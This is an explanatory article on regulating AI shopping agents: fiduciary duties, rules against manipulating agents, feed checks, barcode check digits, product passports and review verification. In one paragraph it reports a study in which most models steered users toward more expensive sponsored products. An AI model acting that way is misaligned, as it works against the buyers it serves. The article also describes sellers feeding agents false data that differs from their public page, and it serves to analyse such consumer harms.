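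If agents do read more carefully, lawmakers could require sellers to disclose less, because an agent can find the information elsewhere, but then a buyer's protection would depend on the quality of the agent. Or they could require more detail in machine-readable form, since an agent can easily process a list of forty charges and conditions that would overwhelm most people. The second option seems better for preventing deception, because each extra field is a specific statement that somebody can hold the seller to.

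The European Law Institute, an association of lawyers, has drafted a model rule against manipulating agents. It would bar businesses from designing or operating an interface in a way likely to distort a digital assistant's ability to do its job. Enforcing the rule would not require proof that a human was fooled. A court would still have to distinguish manipulation from ordinary marketing, such as using the word "premium" in a product title, which might also change which product an agent picks.

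Owens and Law would instead hold AI agents to the fiduciary standard that agency law has long applied to human agents. An estate agent or financial adviser, for example, must act in the client's interest and avoid conflicts. An agent booking a flight would have to find the cheapest one that met the traveller's criteria, even if another airline had paid the agent's developer for a recommendation.

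In a study from the University of Washington and Princeton University, most models steered users towards more expensive sponsored products over identical alternatives, sometimes at double the price. Shoppers who used Walmart's assistant, Sparky, reportedly spent about 35% more than those who didn't. The Walmart figure is weaker evidence, because people planning a large purchase may be more likely to ask for help.

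AI companies may object that loyalty is too hard to specify for systems they don't fully understand. Owens and Law answer that if a company can't make its agent act in good faith, that is a reason not to release it. This answer is persuasive for commissions and paid placement, which a company can identify and refuse, but less so for a choice between better sound and longer battery life, where two honest advisers might disagree.

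If the feed gives a false battery life, even a loyal agent with no conflict of interest will recommend the headphones in good faith. The agent would also need a duty of care, as human agents have, and might have to check any claim that decided an expensive purchase. Bartholomew and Becher propose standardised disclosures, verified by outside auditors, of the sources an agent consults and the sellers it favours. Buyers could then at least see whether the agent checks product claims.

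### What existing checks can verify

Shopping services already check some merchant data against the shop's own page. Google's Merchant Center requires the price and availability in a merchant's feed to match the page. A crawler opens the product's link and compares the price there with the feed. If they differ, Google can correct the listing or stop showing the product. The check needs few resources and catches careless merchants and the simplest kind of bait pricing, but it can also flag an honest shop that changed its price an hour ago.

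As with page markup, a false rating can pass if the shop puts it in both the submitted data and the product page. A crawler that stops at the product page also misses fees added at checkout. A determined seller could recognise the crawler and show it a different page from the one customers see.

Product identifiers help with a different problem, which is knowing what the record describes. Many products have a Global Trade Item Number, the number under the barcode. Its last digit lets software detect typing errors. For the 13-digit number 0123456789012, the calculation multiplies the first twelve digits alternately by 1 and 3 and adds the results:

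```
0 + 3 + 2 + 9 + 4 + 15 + 6 + 21 + 8 + 27 + 0 + 3  =  98
last digit  =  100 − 98  =  2
```

A valid number lets an agent find the same headphones at other shops and on the manufacturer's website, and so check whether they are really unavailable. This comparison doesn't work for a shop's own brand, or for products that a manufacturer numbers differently for each retailer. A valid number also doesn't prove the right product is in the box, because a seller of counterfeits can copy it from the genuine packaging.

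The EU's digital product passport goes further by putting structured information on materials, manufacturing, repair and recycling in an electronic file linked to the product, for example by a QR code. The EU is due to make passports compulsory for various product categories between 2026 and 2030. Few shoppers will read what a casing is made of, but an agent easily could, and a shop would find it harder to falsely claim that a product contains a recycled material if the passport didn't mention it.

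The information in a passport comes largely from the business that puts the product on the market, so it protects buyers better from a retailer's exaggeration than from a manufacturer's. The passport also leaves out most of what this shop could lie about. Price, stock, delivery and customer ratings are part of the seller's offer and can change daily, and a passport might not include battery life unless the rules for the product's category require it.

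Checks on reviews usually confirm that someone ordered the product. In the EU, a trader that displays consumer reviews must explain whether and how it makes sure the reviewers bought or used the product. It may not present reviews as coming from real buyers unless it has taken reasonable steps to check. Tying reviews to purchases makes fakes more expensive because someone has to place an order, but a seller can still refund a friend who buys the $79 headphones and leaves a five-star review. Structured data can also omit the result of the check. A rating of 4.8 in a feed doesn't show how many of the 2,310 reviewers bought the product.

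### Keeping a page that people can read

Nearly all of these checks compare a seller's claim with another version of it. The most useful version for comparison has been the public page, where customers, rivals and journalists can also see a lie. A channel that only machines read makes it easier for a seller to make one claim to agents and another to the public. The shop's page could give the true battery life of 20 hours while its API gave agents a figure of 40. Customers browsing the site would have nothing to complain about, and buyers who used an agent might never see the page.

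However, records are much easier to save and compare than web pages. EU rules require a shop announcing a discount to base it on the lowest price it charged in the previous 30 days. Suppose the headphones sold for 79 throughout March, and on 1 April the shop advertised them as reduced from 129 to 79. Detecting the trick takes saved records from the previous 30 days, which show that the lowest earlier price was 79 and the true reduction is zero. An AI service could run this test overnight on every product in its feeds. Price trackers can do something similar with web pages, but they have to visit each page and adapt whenever its layout changes.

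A false record is also easier to punish than a manipulative design, because it contains a particular value sent by a particular merchant at a particular time. To punish a manipulative page, the regulator often has to show how the design as a whole affected people. Domínguez de Olazábal argues that existing EU law often prohibits dark patterns already, but that it has done little to stop them because unfairness has to be proved through complex assessments. Large cases do succeed, but they can take years. Amazon agreed in September 2025 to pay $2.5 billion to settle the FTC's case over how it signed people up for Prime and made cancelling difficult, more than two years after the FTC sued.

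The advantage of records depends on who keeps them. The AI service holds the most complete log, but it may earn money from the merchants it would be reporting. A regulator needs a right to see the records and a way to search them. The CMA is developing its own detection systems, according to Bristows' *AI agents are starting to act for consumers*. Checking a claim about battery life still requires someone to test the headphones.

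Ranking may become harder to police because each agent receives its own reply and then discards it, whereas anyone can open a results page and see which product comes first. Test queries from a regulator would help, provided the platform couldn't recognise them.

Structured records should make price tricks, fees disclosed late and contradictory claims easier to catch, but only while there is another source to check the records against. This is a good reason to require merchants to keep a public page with the same facts. The shopping agent doesn't have to visit the page, because a separate crawler can compare it with the feed. The crawler can't make purchases, so a pre-ticked box can't lead to an unwanted charge.

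Where a merchant has no page, buyers could do some of the checking themselves. The AI service would show them the claims that decided the purchase, such as "40 hours on one charge, according to the seller", and keep a copy with the order. A buyer whose headphones ran out of charge after 20 hours would then know that the seller had promised more, and could prove it when asking for a refund.
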